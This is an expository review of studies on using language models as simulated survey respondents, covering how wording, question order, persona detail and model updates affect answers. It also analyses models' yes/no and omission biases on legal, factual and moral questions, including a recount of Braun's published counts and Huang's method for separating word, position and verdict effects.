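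Inconsistent answers are often close together. *The Generation Gap* (2024) put 249 World Values Survey questions to models using eight prompts and found inconsistent answers on 56.3% of the questions. But on 95.5%, more than half of the answers fell on one option or its neighbours. A shift from "agree" to "strongly agree" counts as an inconsistency but may hardly affect a survey's conclusion.

Whether wording matters more than other choices depends on the topic. In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh (2026) ran 600 combinations of model, persona, question framing, temperature and other settings on three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies. On gun control, framing explained 16% of the variance in answers and the choice of model explained 6.5%. On the other two questions, the choice of model mattered most.

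The direction of the gap between Democrats and Republicans was much more stable. It matched expectations in 95% of the combinations on two questions and 83% on the third. However, on the questions that Crainic and colleagues considered well posed, the simulated gap was 1.71 to 2.17 times the size of the real one. A simulation like this could support a claim about which party is more favourable to a policy, but not about how far apart the parties are. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues more generally that researchers need more extensive checks for policy guidance than for an exploratory result.

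### Earlier questions and answers

People's answers also depend on what they have just been asked. In September 1997, a Gallup poll asked half of its respondents about Bill Clinton and then Al Gore, and the other half in the reverse order. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) uses this poll to introduce a test for models. The answers to each question may change with the order, but the share of respondents who say yes to one question and no to the other should stay the same. Human polls tend to satisfy this rule, called the QQ equality. A model that said yes to everything would also satisfy it, because it would never give a mismatched pair in either order, so passing the test is not evidence against acquiescence.

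A language model carries no mood or train of thought from one prompt to the next, so earlier answers affect later ones only if the software keeps them in the prompt. Li and colleagues use this deliberately in *SCBO*, putting several questions in one prompt and ordering them so that reliable answers come before harder questions. The model cannot revise an earlier answer in light of a later one.

The same process can let one randomly drawn answer affect the rest of the interview. Suppose the retired nurse has a 30% chance of saying there is no duty to vote, and the software happens to draw that answer. The model will then tend to make her later answers consistent with it.

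*Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) measured the effect of order when a Gemini model answered a whole questionnaire in one prompt. Randomising the order raised average scores on the five-point scales by 0.05 to 0.30 and reduced the average error against a real Korean survey from 16.8 to 14.8 percentage points. Results for some questions shifted by as much as the average error, but the simulation still overestimated and underestimated the same behaviours.

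Some models are much more sensitive to question order than others. In the personality tests of *CAPE* (2025), GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo produced stable profiles in any order, while the profiles of Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B shifted considerably, especially when questions about the same trait were grouped together. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) found that order effects can also differ between post-training releases and between system prompts, the instructions that come before a conversation. Disabling part of a model's internal processing weakened the link between answers, but in some models it also changed the answers to questions asked alone.

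An agent's own earlier words can have a particularly strong influence on its answers. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) had Korean personas debate policy questions and polled them after each round. When the prompt omitted an agent's starting position, about half of the agents changed sides over three rounds. Restating the position in a single line sharply reduced this in all six models. Agents changed sides more often again when the researchers removed each agent's own turns from the poll prompt, but not when they removed the turns of another agent on the same side.

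Clearing the memory after each question avoids these problems but can make an agent's answers inconsistent. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* notes that if the model answers every question separately, then among agents with the same profile, no answer depends on any other. A simulated nurse could support compulsory voting in one answer and deny any duty to vote in the next because the model drew the two answers independently.

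### How the researcher builds the persona

Researchers usually want the persona to influence the answers more than any other part of the prompt does. But the persona can change the answers greatly without making them more accurate. In the Korean study, Jang and colleagues gave GPT-6-sol eight policy questions, each with two opposing positions, and varied how much information about the respondent the prompt included. The table shows the share choosing one of the positions on three of the questions, and the average gap from the human survey across all eight.

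| Information in the prompt | Climate strategy | Climate technology | Housing | Average gap, all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 1% | 100% | 49% | 41 points |
| "Korean citizen" only | 19% | 100% | 50% | 39 points |
| Sex, age, education and region | 89% | 76% | 97% | 30 points |
| The same, with a life narrative | 97% | 12% | 98% | 31 points |
| Human survey | 70% | 51% | 53% | – |

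Adding the narrative moved the climate technology answer by 64 points, from well above the human figure to well below it, while the average gap barely changed. The prompts without demographic details came closest to the human result on housing, probably by accident, since they were far off on the other questions.

Details that real people supply about themselves seem to help more. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, recruited 1,052 Americans for two-hour interviews with an AI interviewer, followed by surveys and experiments. They then built agents of each person and tested whether the agents answered General Social Survey questions as that person had. In the latest version of the paper, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, agents given only demographic details matched 60.4% of answers, compared with 69.4% for agents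 given the interview transcript, 69.3% for agents given the person's answers to other survey questions, and 72.8% for agents given both the transcript and those answers.

A short paragraph that participants wrote about themselves did no better than demographics, at 59.7%. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each interview, they still got 67.1%. The amount and source of the text both seem to matter, though with diminishing returns to length.

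In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about attitudes to retirement. They compared agents given seven demographic facts about a person with agents also given about 175 of that person's survey answers. The agents with only demographic facts gave opinion answers that clustered around the average, and they answered factual questions about finance correctly more often than people do. The longer profiles reduced both problems but didn't eliminate them.

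However, basing agents on people's real self-reports does not guarantee that the agents will answer as those people did. Jang and colleagues also built agents from the records of participants in a 2017 Korean poll on nuclear power, and these agents failed to reproduce the participants' initial opinions.

### Changes to a hosted model

Most commercial models run on the developer's servers, so the developer can retrain or replace the model behind a given name. A researcher who then reruns the same code with the same personas may get different answers and find nothing in their own files that explains the change.

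Unannounced model updates are a recognised problem, but the size of their effect on surveys is uncertain. Rupprecht and colleagues warn that such changes may have affected their Gemini results. *Answering the persona, not the person* cites work by Bisbee and colleagues which found that synthetic answers were sensitive to timing as well as wording. In Brucks and Toubia's similarity task, GPT-3 chose the first option 53% of the time and GPT-4 63%. A silent update would probably change less than a new generation does, but the comparison shows that an update does not necessarily reduce bias.

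Brucks and Toubia guarded against such changes by requesting a version of GPT-4 frozen in June 2023. Huang treats the model version, the request settings and the date as part of the measuring instrument. Researchers can also download an open-weight model and keep the file.

If none of these is possible, they can at least repeat a fixed set of questions later. With 10,000 draws on each date and a probability near one half, a change of more than about 1.4 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance.

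### People change their answers too

People do not answer surveys with perfect consistency, so it would be unfair to expect it from simulated respondents. Park and colleagues asked their participants the same General Social Survey questions twice, two weeks apart, and the participants repeated 79.5% of their answers. Those who changed an answer may have changed their minds, misread the question or never had a firm opinion.

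Researchers can allow for this by dividing an agent's accuracy by the person's self-consistency:

normalised accuracy = agent's agreement with the person / person's agreement with themselves.

The ratio is 0.87 (69.4 / 79.5) for the interview agents, 0.92 for the agents with both interviews and surveys, and 0.76 for the demographic agents.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because giving everyone the sample's most common answer to each question would already match 59.3% of answers, for a normalised accuracy of 0.75. The demographic agents barely beat this baseline. The interview agents close 50% of the gap between the baseline and people's own consistency, the combined agents 67% and the demographic agents only 5%.

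An agent can match a person's answers more often than she repeats them herself, so her self-consistency is not a strict upper limit. Suppose she gives her usual answer to a yes/no question 90% of the time, and her lapses are independent. Her answers on two occasions will agree 82% of the time, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. An agent that always gave her usual answer would match 90% of her answers, for a normalised accuracy of 0.90/0.82, or 1.10. Park and colleagues therefore describe the retest as a benchmark.

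People and models can also change their answers at similar rates for unrelated reasons. When Jang and colleagues asked their agents the same questions again without any debate in between, 16% of the answers changed (5 to 30% across models). Park's participants changed about 20% of their answers, but they had lived through two ordinary weeks between surveys, while nothing had happened to the agents.

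### Too little variation between agents

Simulated answers may vary too much between prompts and still vary too little between agents. Changing the wording or option order tends to move many agents in the same direction, because they all run on the same model. Agents given the same background also differ from each other much less than real people who share a background.

Under the original questionnaire, two Korean personas of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of options 46 to 47% of the time. Two real people who matched on these characteristics did so 4 to 8% of the time.

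*Answering the persona, not the person* examined where the missing variation should have come from. Its 14,000 agents each represented one participant in the European Social Survey, and two models answered 15 attitude questions for them. The characteristics in the persona explained about 19% of the variation in real people's answers. The variation they explained in the agents' answers was equal to 62% of the total human variation with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% with GPT-5-mini. With Gemini, the agents' answers correlated at 0.59 with the typical answer for their profile, but at only 0.28 with the answers of the person they represented. With GPT-5-mini, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.26.

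Running the same persona repeatedly added only 12% as much variation as the persona left unexplained in people's answers. Even if it had added more, the researcher could not have learned from random variation which retired nurse disagrees with the others, or why.

Richer personas also make the variation in answers more realistic. Park's agents given only demographic details had answers with a standard deviation 0.70 times that of the participants, compared with 0.87 times for agents given interviews and surveys. The demographic agents' opinions were also too closely linked. The average correlation between pairs of questions was 0.36 for these agents, 0.21 for the richer agents and 0.12 for the participants. A researcher who used the demographic agents to study how opinions fit together would conclude that people's opinions are much more closely linked than they are.

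Models fail in different ways. GPT-4o, an older model, showed little narrowing in Park's demographic simulations. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* found that some models clustered around typical combinations of answers, while others produced combinations unlike those of any real respondent.

Uniform answers also make a survey look more precise than it is. On the Korean climate strategy question, 97% of the 640 full personas chose the same position. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.7 points and a 95% margin of error of about 1.3 points, but in the human survey only 70% chose that position.

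## Whether models lean towards yes or no

If models acquiesce as people do, they should support an option more often when asked a yes/no question about it than when asked to choose between it and an alternative. Several research groups have tested this, and their conclusions conflict.

A researcher has to know what an unbiased respondent would have answered before calling a share of yes answers too high. Some experiments take this benchmark from the original two-option question, some from an opposite question and some from an answer key. Their results conflict partly because they use different benchmarks.

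### Asking "Wouldn't you agree?"

*Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used 176 two-option opinion questions from the American Trends Panel, a Pew Research Center survey. One asked whether the United States was more united or more divided than before the coronavirus outbreak. The researchers rewrote it to begin "Wouldn't you agree that the United States is more united now", with yes and no as the options. Each rewritten question suggested the option that had come first in the original.

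They drew 50 answers to each version from nine models, at a temperature of 1 and without personas. For each pair of questions they measured

Δ = share answering yes to the new version − share choosing the first option in the original.

If 20 of the 50 original answers were "more united" and 26 of the 50 new answers were yes, Δ would be 12 percentage points. A positive average over all 176 pairs means the model, on average, supports an option more when the question asserts it.

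The average was positive for eight of the nine models and statistically significant for six of them, at between 1.9 and 18.5 points. Llama 2 13B's average was significantly negative, at −11.9 points. The mean across the nine models is 4.7 points, about half the traditional figure of ten points for humans.

That looks like a weak form of human acquiescence, but Tjuatja and colleagues concluded that the models did not generally behave like people. They also tested four other biases known from human surveys, and no model matched the human pattern on all five. Typing errors also changed the models' answers, although earlier research had found that they don't affect people's. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the "Wouldn't you agree" version raised support for the first option by 5.5 points. Misspelling the original questions lowered it by 11.7 points, and two ways of scrambling the letters inside words lowered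 it by 19.1 and 28.7 points. A shift of five or six points is poor evidence of a tendency to agree when scrambled letters can cause a much larger one.

This objection is weaker for the larger models. Llama 2 70B, its chat version and Solar, another model built on Llama 2 70B, had the three largest shifts towards yes, at 7.3, 11.1 and 18.5 points. None of the three reacted significantly to typing errors on these 176 questions, although all three did on some of the others. So the experiment gives better evidence of a lean towards yes than its overall conclusion suggests, at least for some models of that generation.

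People who are confident of their opinions are less affected by changes in wording, but Tjuatja and colleagues found no consistent link between a model's uncertainty and how much its answers shifted. They measured uncertainty by how evenly the model's 50 answers were spread over the options.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers left out GPT-4 because it gave a valid answer only about 21 times in 50, often replying instead that it was a language model. The wording "Wouldn't you agree" is also a problem, because it signals that the questioner expects a yes, and its negative can make the meaning of yes and no unclear.

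### Braun's test on legal texts

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, raised this objection to the wording and ran a much larger test. It used 7,595 classification questions about legal texts, from seven English datasets, one German and one Polish. Most of them asked about a contract clause, such as whether it limited a party's liability. The largest English dataset asked whether a sentence contained a definition. Five models answered every question in five phrasings, with one-word answers and no memory of earlier questions:

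| Phrasing | Example | Answer equivalent to option A |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | What kind of clause is this? "Valid" or "Void" | Valid |
| Yes/no | Is this clause valid? | Yes |
| Agree | Do you agree that this clause is valid? | Yes |
| Negated | Don't you agree that this clause is valid? | Yes, though the wording is ambiguous |
| Disagree | Do you disagree that this clause is valid? | No |

If the models were acquiescent, they would answer yes in the yes/no and agree phrasings more often than they chose option A in the neutral one. In English, Braun found the opposite in all five models. Llama-3.1-8B chose option B 479 times in the neutral phrasing but answered no 1,391 times in the yes/no phrasing, an increase of 190%. Across the models, the increase ranged from 31% to 203% for the yes/no phrasing and from 29% to 187% for the agree phrasing.

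Braun concluded that models answering in English are biased towards the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. If the models instead tended to disagree, they should often have answered "yes" when asked whether they disagree, but four of the five answered "no" to that question more often than they had chosen option B in the neutral phrasing. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish. Braun also concluded that models are poorly suited to simulating human answers to surveys.

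In English, changing "Do you agree" to the more leading "Don't you agree" raised the share of yes answers by 4 to 8 percentage points in all five models. That is about as large as the average shift that Tjuatja and colleagues found, so leading wording could account for much of their result. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models.

### Recounting Braun's answers

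Braun's conclusion depends on a comparison with the neutral phrasing that is questionable for the disagree question. Answering no to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means that the clause is valid, which is option A, but Braun compared the number of no answers with the number of times the model had chosen option B. Llama-3.1-8B answered no 1,390 times, far more than its 479 choices of option B. But it had chosen option A 2,915 times, and a consistent respondent would have answered no equally often. By that standard, Llama-3.1-8B and the other four models all answered no too rarely.

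The agree and disagree questions can also be compared with each other, without the neutral phrasing. A respondent who answers yes to one should answer no to the other, so across the 3,394 English items an unbiased model should give 3,394 yes answers to the two questions combined, however it classifies the clauses. Braun does not report these totals. The last two columns of the table are a new calculation from the published counts, and the bottom row gives the correct numbers according to the datasets' answer keys.

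| Model | Chose A, neutral | Yes to "agree" | Yes to "disagree" | Total yes | Difference from 3,394 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,915 | 2,279 | 2,004 | 4,283 | +889 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2,704 | 1,416 | 2,660 | 4,076 | +682 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2,985 | 2,557 | 1,789 | 4,346 | +952 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,768 | 1,289 | 3,125 | 4,414 | +1,020 |
| GPT-4o | 2,129 | 1,417 | 1,918 | 3,335 | −59 |
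| Answer key | 1,679 | 1,679 | 1,715 | 3,394 | 0 |

Four of the five models answered yes too often, and GPT-4o was almost exactly balanced. The human studies behind the ten-point figure measured the gap between the share of people who agreed with a statement and the share who disagreed with its opposite. The equivalent gap is 20 to 30 points for the four models and −2 points for GPT-4o.

By the same calculation, all five models lean towards yes in Polish, with gaps from 7 to 62 points. In German, two models lean towards yes (by 16 and 34 points), two lean towards no (by 4 and 15 points) and GPT-4o is balanced.

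Braun's comparison treats a model's answers to the neutral phrasing as unbiased, which is doubtful because most of the models heavily favoured option A, which Braun always named first. On the 1,246 clauses about limits on liability, Mistral-Small-24B answered "Cap" every time and GPT-4o did so 1,226 times, although only 623 of the clauses contained a cap. The wording may be partly responsible, since the alternative, "Uncapped", is an odd description of a clause that does not mention limits. Four of the five models also classified more of the English items correctly with the agree phrasing than with the neutral one, which makes the neutral phrasing a poor benchmark for bias. With the agree phrasing, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 68% to 82%, and Mistral's from 58% to 80%.

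The new calculation also assumes that a model treats "agree" and "disagree" as opposites. A model that ignored the "dis" would give the same answer to both questions, and its total would be twice its number of yes answers to "agree". This could help explain the excess for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-27B, but not for Mistral or Llama-3.3-70B, which answered yes to fewer than half of the "agree" questions and so would have had totals below 3,394.

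The calculation is also correct only if the published table labels the yes and no answers to the disagree question correctly. Braun's accuracy figures suggest that it does. With the labels as printed, GPT-4o answered 72% of the English disagree questions correctly. If the labels were reversed, it would have answered only 28% correctly, which is unlikely for a model that got 82% of the agree questions right.

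Even so, the totals do not prove that these models generally lean towards yes. Mistral answered yes to 42% of the agree questions, where the correct share was 49%, and to 78% of the disagree questions, where the correct share was 51%. For Llama-3.3-70B the shares were 38% and 92%. A researcher who asked only the agree questions would conclude that these models lean towards no. Yes also came before no in the instructions, so some of the excess yes answers may reflect a preference for the first answer listed.

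Unlike survey questions, Braun's questions concern matters of fact, such as whether a sentence contains a definition. A model that knows the answer has less room for bias than one with no firm opinion. Parikh also objects that the questions always name option A. For example, Braun asked whether a clause specified a cap on liability, but never whether it left liability uncapped.

### Factual questions and logic

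An answer key provides a benchmark that does not depend on any other phrasing. In 2025, Bhatt and Ivanova, in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, used two sets of factual questions for which yes was the right answer exactly half the time. One set asked about general knowledge, such as whether an iguana, or a trolley, basks in the sun. The other gave a sentence of context first. If Chao is making Yan's job easier, is Chao helping Yan? They defined bias as

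bias = (number of yes answers − number of no answers) / number of questions.

A model that always answers yes scores +1, one that always answers no scores −1, and one that answers yes to 60 of 100 questions scores +0.2. The researchers tested 16 open-weight models from four families and read the probabilities of yes and no directly, so random sampling did not affect the scores.

The models were biased, but not in a consistent direction. When they saw only the question, all four families leaned towards yes on the general-knowledge set. On the set with context, three of the four leaned towards no. Adding an instruction and two worked examples, one answered yes and one answered no, switched the MPT family from yes to no on the general-knowledge set and the Falcon family from yes to no on the set with context.

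Models from the same family generally leaned the same way on a given set and prompt, whatever their size. Instruction-tuned versions were less biased than their base models on average, by 0.04 to 0.17 on the scale above. Bhatt and Ivanova also removed most of the bias by adjusting the probabilities with a correction estimated separately for each set. There would be little reason to estimate it separately if each model had one fixed lean.

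This measure counts mistakes, and not all mistakes come from a habit of saying yes. A model that wrongly believed that many objects bask in the sun would score as biased towards yes, so a single set of questions may not be enough to tell a mistaken belief from a response bias.

Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, reduced this problem by reversing the questions. They gave 29 models short logic problems, 14,320 in all. In one, the model is told that someone will probably attend a party and is asked whether it is true that this person might attend. The right answer is yes, but it becomes no if the model is asked whether the statement is false. For problems with invalid inferences, the right answers were reversed.

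Each model's score was the lower of its accuracy on questions where yes was right and its accuracy on questions where no was right. A model that always answered yes would get half of a balanced test right but score zero on this measure. Only 9 of the 29 models scored better than chance. Most had a fixed preference for one answer, some strongly for yes and others strongly for no.

The wording of a negation also mattered. Accuracy differed by as much as 64 percentage points between questions with the same meaning, such as whether a conclusion is "incorrect" and whether it is "not correct". This is another reason for caution about Braun's disagree question, which had only one wording per dataset.

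### Moral dilemmas

The best-known evidence that models lean towards no comes from moral dilemmas. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares models with several hundred people in each of three studies. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025).

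Answering "no" to a moral question, unlike a factual one, often means choosing to do nothing. For example, a respondent might be asked whether they would leave an important call to help a roommate with a serious problem. They might answer "no" because they prefer that word or because they prefer inaction, which psychologists call omission bias. In the first study, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did.

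To separate the two, Cheung and colleagues also reversed the question. They might ask whether you would stay on the call and not help. A respondent who answers no to both versions has first decided to stay and then to leave, so a preference for staying cannot explain both answers. In the second study, which had 474 human participants, most models leaned towards no in this way, but the people did not. An earlier version of the paper named GPT-4o as the one exception.

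The third study, with 491 human participants, found the same biases in everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Switching between the two versions of a question made an average difference of 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*.

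This is stronger evidence of a lean towards no than Braun's, because it compares opposite questions and includes human answers to the same dilemmas. It still covers only four models from three companies. The main set contained just 13 moral dilemmas, so a few unusual ones could considerably affect the averages.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, wrote a larger set of 218 dilemmas in pairs. In one, a friend could put down a badly injured deer. One version asks whether you would have the friend do it, and the other asks whether you would stop a friend who is about to. Answering no to both means doing nothing each time, although the deer lives in one case and dies in the other. Eight models answered both versions:

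| Model | No to both | Yes to both |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49% | 5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 30% | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27% | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% |

Seven of the eight models answered "no" to both versions of a dilemma more often than they answered "yes" to both, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did the reverse. In each of the three model families represented by two models, the larger model answered "no" to both versions less often. Because "no" always means inaction in this design, Lee and colleagues cannot distinguish a preference for the word "no" from a reluctance to act. They interpret their results as omission bias, and they chose dilemmas that were likely to expose it. On average, the models answered "no" to both versions in 30% of the chosen dilemmas, compared with about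 17% in a random sample from the full pool.

Newer models differ in whether they lean towards no on moral dilemmas. Huang asked ten recent models whether they approved of an action and whether they opposed it, and measured how much the answer format shifted their answers on a scale from −1 (always no) to +1 (always yes). Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 with reasoning turned off. GPT-5.6-Luna scored −0.08, too small to distinguish from zero, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored slightly above zero. These scores combine the effects of the answer words and their positions, so the −0.91 does not reflect only a preference for the word "no".

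### Why the results conflict

The findings conflict partly because the questions covered different subjects. The clearest evidence of a lean towards no comes from moral dilemmas, where caution may make a model less likely to approve. Tjuatja and colleagues found shifts towards yes on ordinary opinion questions with leading wording. The factual questions produced leans in both directions.

The lean also differs between models. Hasan and colleagues found that some models lean towards yes and others towards no on identical questions, and so did Lee and colleagues. A study of four or five models can easily suggest a general rule that a different selection would contradict.

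Parikh's study of 106 models and 20 personal decisions suggests that the wording of a neutral question can also determine whether models appear to lean towards yes or no. A respondent who prefers one of two cat names should answer yes to only one of the questions "Is Luna the better choice?" and "Is Willow the better choice?", so the share of yes answers should be 50%. Averaged over all the models and decisions, it was 48%. The share fell to 31% when the prompt also named the other option, and rose to 71% when the question was worded as "Should I go with Luna?"

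Neither the 31% nor the 71% necessarily reflects a bias towards a word. A model that sees both names may answer no twice because it considers them equally good. It may also answer yes twice when asked whether to go with each name, because both are acceptable. A benchmark of 50% is appropriate only if exactly one of the two answers can be yes. Many pairs of survey statements don't meet this condition. For example, someone could reasonably agree that the government should spend more on schools and also that it should spend more on hospitals.

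Leading phrases also affect models differently. Parikh compared "Is Luna the better choice?" with "Luna is the better choice, right?" The second version significantly lowered agreement in 35 models and significantly raised it in 8. In most of the model families, adding "right?" tended to make older models agree more and newer ones agree less. The effect Tjuatja and colleagues found with "Wouldn't you agree" may therefore not hold for current models, although Parikh did not test that phrase.

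These studies also provide little evidence about simulated respondents. Tjuatja and colleagues used real survey questions but gave the models no personas. Parikh's questions came from a user asking for advice, and Braun, Bhatt and Ivanova, and Hasan and colleagues asked questions that had right answers. A persona changes the probabilities of yes and no, so it could strengthen, weaken or reverse the lean a model shows without one.

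The same model can appear to lean towards yes or towards no depending on how the question is worded. In Parikh's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered yes to 24% of the questions about whether one option was better, to 2% when the prompt named both options, and to 59% when the user asked whether to go with one of them. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much older model, answered yes to 91% of the questions about whether one option was better, so it must often have said that each of the two was better than the other. Its share of yes answers fell to 56% when the prompt named both options.

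## Separating the opinion from the form of the answer

Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of −0.91 on moral dilemmas shows that it answered "no" far too often, but does not explain why. Someone who answers "yes" endorses what the question asserts (the verdict), uses the word "yes", and usually picks the option that came first in the prompt. A model that leans towards "no" might therefore tend to reject whatever it is asked about, favour the word "no", or favour the last option. Huang separated these possibilities by changing one feature of the question at a time.

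### Reversing the question

The first step is a flipped pair. Suppose that one prompt asks "Do you approve of compulsory voting?" and another asks "Do you oppose compulsory voting?" A consistent supporter answers yes to the first and no to the second. Let p₁ be the model's probability of supporting compulsory voting when "yes" expresses support, and p₂ its probability of supporting it when "no" does. The model's stance z and bias b are

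z = p₁ + p₂ − 1

b = p₁ − p₂.

Both quantities run from −1 to +1. A favourable opinion raises both probabilities, which increases their sum. A preference for yes changes the difference between them, because it raises p₁ and lowers p₂.

If p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.3, then z is 0.2 and b is 0.6. The model mildly supports compulsory voting, with 60% of its answers in favour on average, but it also has a strong tendency to answer yes. A researcher would have reported 90% support from the first question alone and 30% from the second alone.

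The recount of Braun's data measured the same bias from the total number of yes answers. Here the model answers yes to the first question 90% of the time and to the second 70% of the time, for a total of 1.6, which is 0.6 more than a consistent respondent's total of 1.

The formulas cannot recover an opinion that never affects the answers. If a model always answers no, p₁ is 0 and p₂ is 1, so z is 0 whatever the model would otherwise have favoured.

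### Reversing the order of the options

If both prompts end with "Answer yes or no", the flipped pair cannot distinguish a preference for the word "yes" from a preference for the first option. The second step is to repeat the pair with "no" first. A preference for the word still pulls towards "yes", but a preference for the first option now pulls towards "no". Averaging the two biases gives the word's part, and half the difference gives the position's part:

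word = (b with yes first + b with no first) / 2

position = (b with yes first − b with no first) / 2.

Suppose b is 0.7 with yes first and 0.5 with no first. The word part is then 0.6 and the position part is 0.1. The two parts add up to 0.7 when yes comes first and partly cancel, leaving 0.5, when no comes first. A negative position part would mean a pull towards the last option.

Huang used twelve such pairs for each dilemma so that the result would not depend on one phrasing. Only the verb changed within each pair.

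### Replacing yes and no with neutral labels

The word part still has two possible sources, because "yes" is both a word and an affirmative verdict. Huang therefore also asked for a letter, as in "Answer ONLY with a single letter: 'A' for yes or 'B' for no". The third step varies the question, the letter that stands for yes and the order of the two options, which makes eight versions. The table shows how four respondents would answer if each had only one preference:

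| Question | Options, in order | Supports the policy | Favours the letter A | Favours the first option | Prefers to affirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve? | A = yes, B = no | A | A | A | A |
| Approve? | B = no, A = yes | A | A | B | A |
| Approve? | A = no, B = yes | B | A | A | B |
| Approve? | B = yes, A = no | B | A | B | B |
| Oppose? | A = yes, B = no | B | A | A | A |
| Oppose? | B = no, A = yes | B | A | B | A |
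| Oppose? | A = no, B = yes | A | A | A | B |
| Oppose? | B = yes, A = no | A | A | B | B |

Any two of these respondents choose the same answer in exactly four of the eight versions, so the right averages can separate their preferences. For instance, the respondents who support the policy, favour the letter A or favour the first option each give the affirmative verdict four times and the negative verdict four times. Only the respondent who prefers to affirm gives the affirmative verdict all eight times.

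Huang calls this last preference "verdict attachment". It is the share of affirmative verdicts minus the share of negative ones, averaged over the eight versions. A model with no such preference scores 0, and one that affirms 75% of the time scores 0.5.

### What Huang found in ten models

Huang applied the design to 20 moral dilemmas on topics such as sacrificing some people to save others, redistributing money and assisted dying. The study tested ten frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 23 configurations, each pairing a model with a reasoning setting. Each of the 1.35 million trials used a fresh context and a temperature of 1. Some models refused to answer two dilemmas about a vet, so the main results use the other 18.

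The table shows selected results. Reasoning was off for the first six models, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ran only with a high reasoning setting. The flip result is the bias when "yes" comes first. It equals the sum of the word and position parts, apart from rounding. Positive numbers mean a pull towards "yes", the first option or the affirmative verdict.

| Model | Flip result | Word | Position | Verdict attachment (A/B labels) |
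|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.05 | +0.01 |

Sonnet 4.5 leaned mostly towards the word "no". When "yes" came first, the model answered yes to only about 5% of the questions, whether they asked about approving or opposing. When "no" came first, it answered yes to about 26%. If the model had preferred to reject things, it should also have rejected them when it answered with letters, but its verdict attachment was close to zero in that format.

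Sonnet 4.5 was still biased when the options were neutral letters, favouring B with a label pull of −0.40. Its figures also have extra uncertainty, because Huang's software could read only 81% of its yes/no answers and only 11 dilemmas contributed to its letter results. The lean towards "no" is too large to be in serious doubt, but its exact size is less certain.

In every configuration, at least one of Huang's estimates of bias had a 95% interval that excluded zero. Chance alone would produce about 14 such results among the 276 estimates, but Huang found 139. After a correction for the number of tests, and ignoring biases smaller than 0.05, 20 of the 23 configurations still showed some bias. Newer models were not consistently less biased than older ones.

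### Whether GPT-5.6-Luna prefers to affirm

GPT-5.6-Luna's flip result was near zero, so it would have passed a test that used only flipped yes/no questions. But with the letters A and B, its verdict attachment was +0.42, the largest in the study, which means the model gave the affirmative verdict 71% of the time, whether the question asked about approving or opposing. The attachment also appeared with numbers, plus and minus signs, Chinese words and the phrases "I do" and "I do not". It ranged from +0.16 to +0.42 across all five sets of labels and three reasoning settings.

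Huang concludes that balancing a yes/no test cannot expose this preference. That explanation seems incomplete, because by the formulas above, a model that generally preferred to affirm would also answer yes too often to plain yes/no questions, and Luna did not. A bias against the word "yes" could have cancelled the preference, but the other labels give little sign of one. Luna had almost no preference between the Chinese words for yes and no (+0.02), and it favoured "I do" over "I do not" (+0.29). Much of the attachment seems more likely to arise when the model has to translate its answer into a code.

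The attachment also depends on how the question is reversed. In another experiment, Huang replaced the approve/oppose pairs with questions about opposite actions, similar to those Cheung and colleagues asked. Luna's attachment with letters fell from +0.42 to +0.13, and its interval included zero. In the yes/no version, the word part moved from −0.03 to −0.29, showing a pull towards "no".

One possible reason is that "approve" and "oppose" are not perfect opposites. A respondent with mixed feelings might both approve of an action and oppose it, but cannot take two opposite courses at once. Sonnet 4.5's lean towards the word "no", by contrast, strengthened from −0.70 to −0.85 with the new questions. The evidence for this lean is therefore much stronger than the evidence that Luna generally prefers to affirm.

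### Why bias is largest when a model is nearly undecided

A preference for the word "yes" or "no" affects a model's answer most when the model is nearly undecided, because even a small preference can then determine the answer. A model that strongly opposes an action will reject it under either wording of the question.

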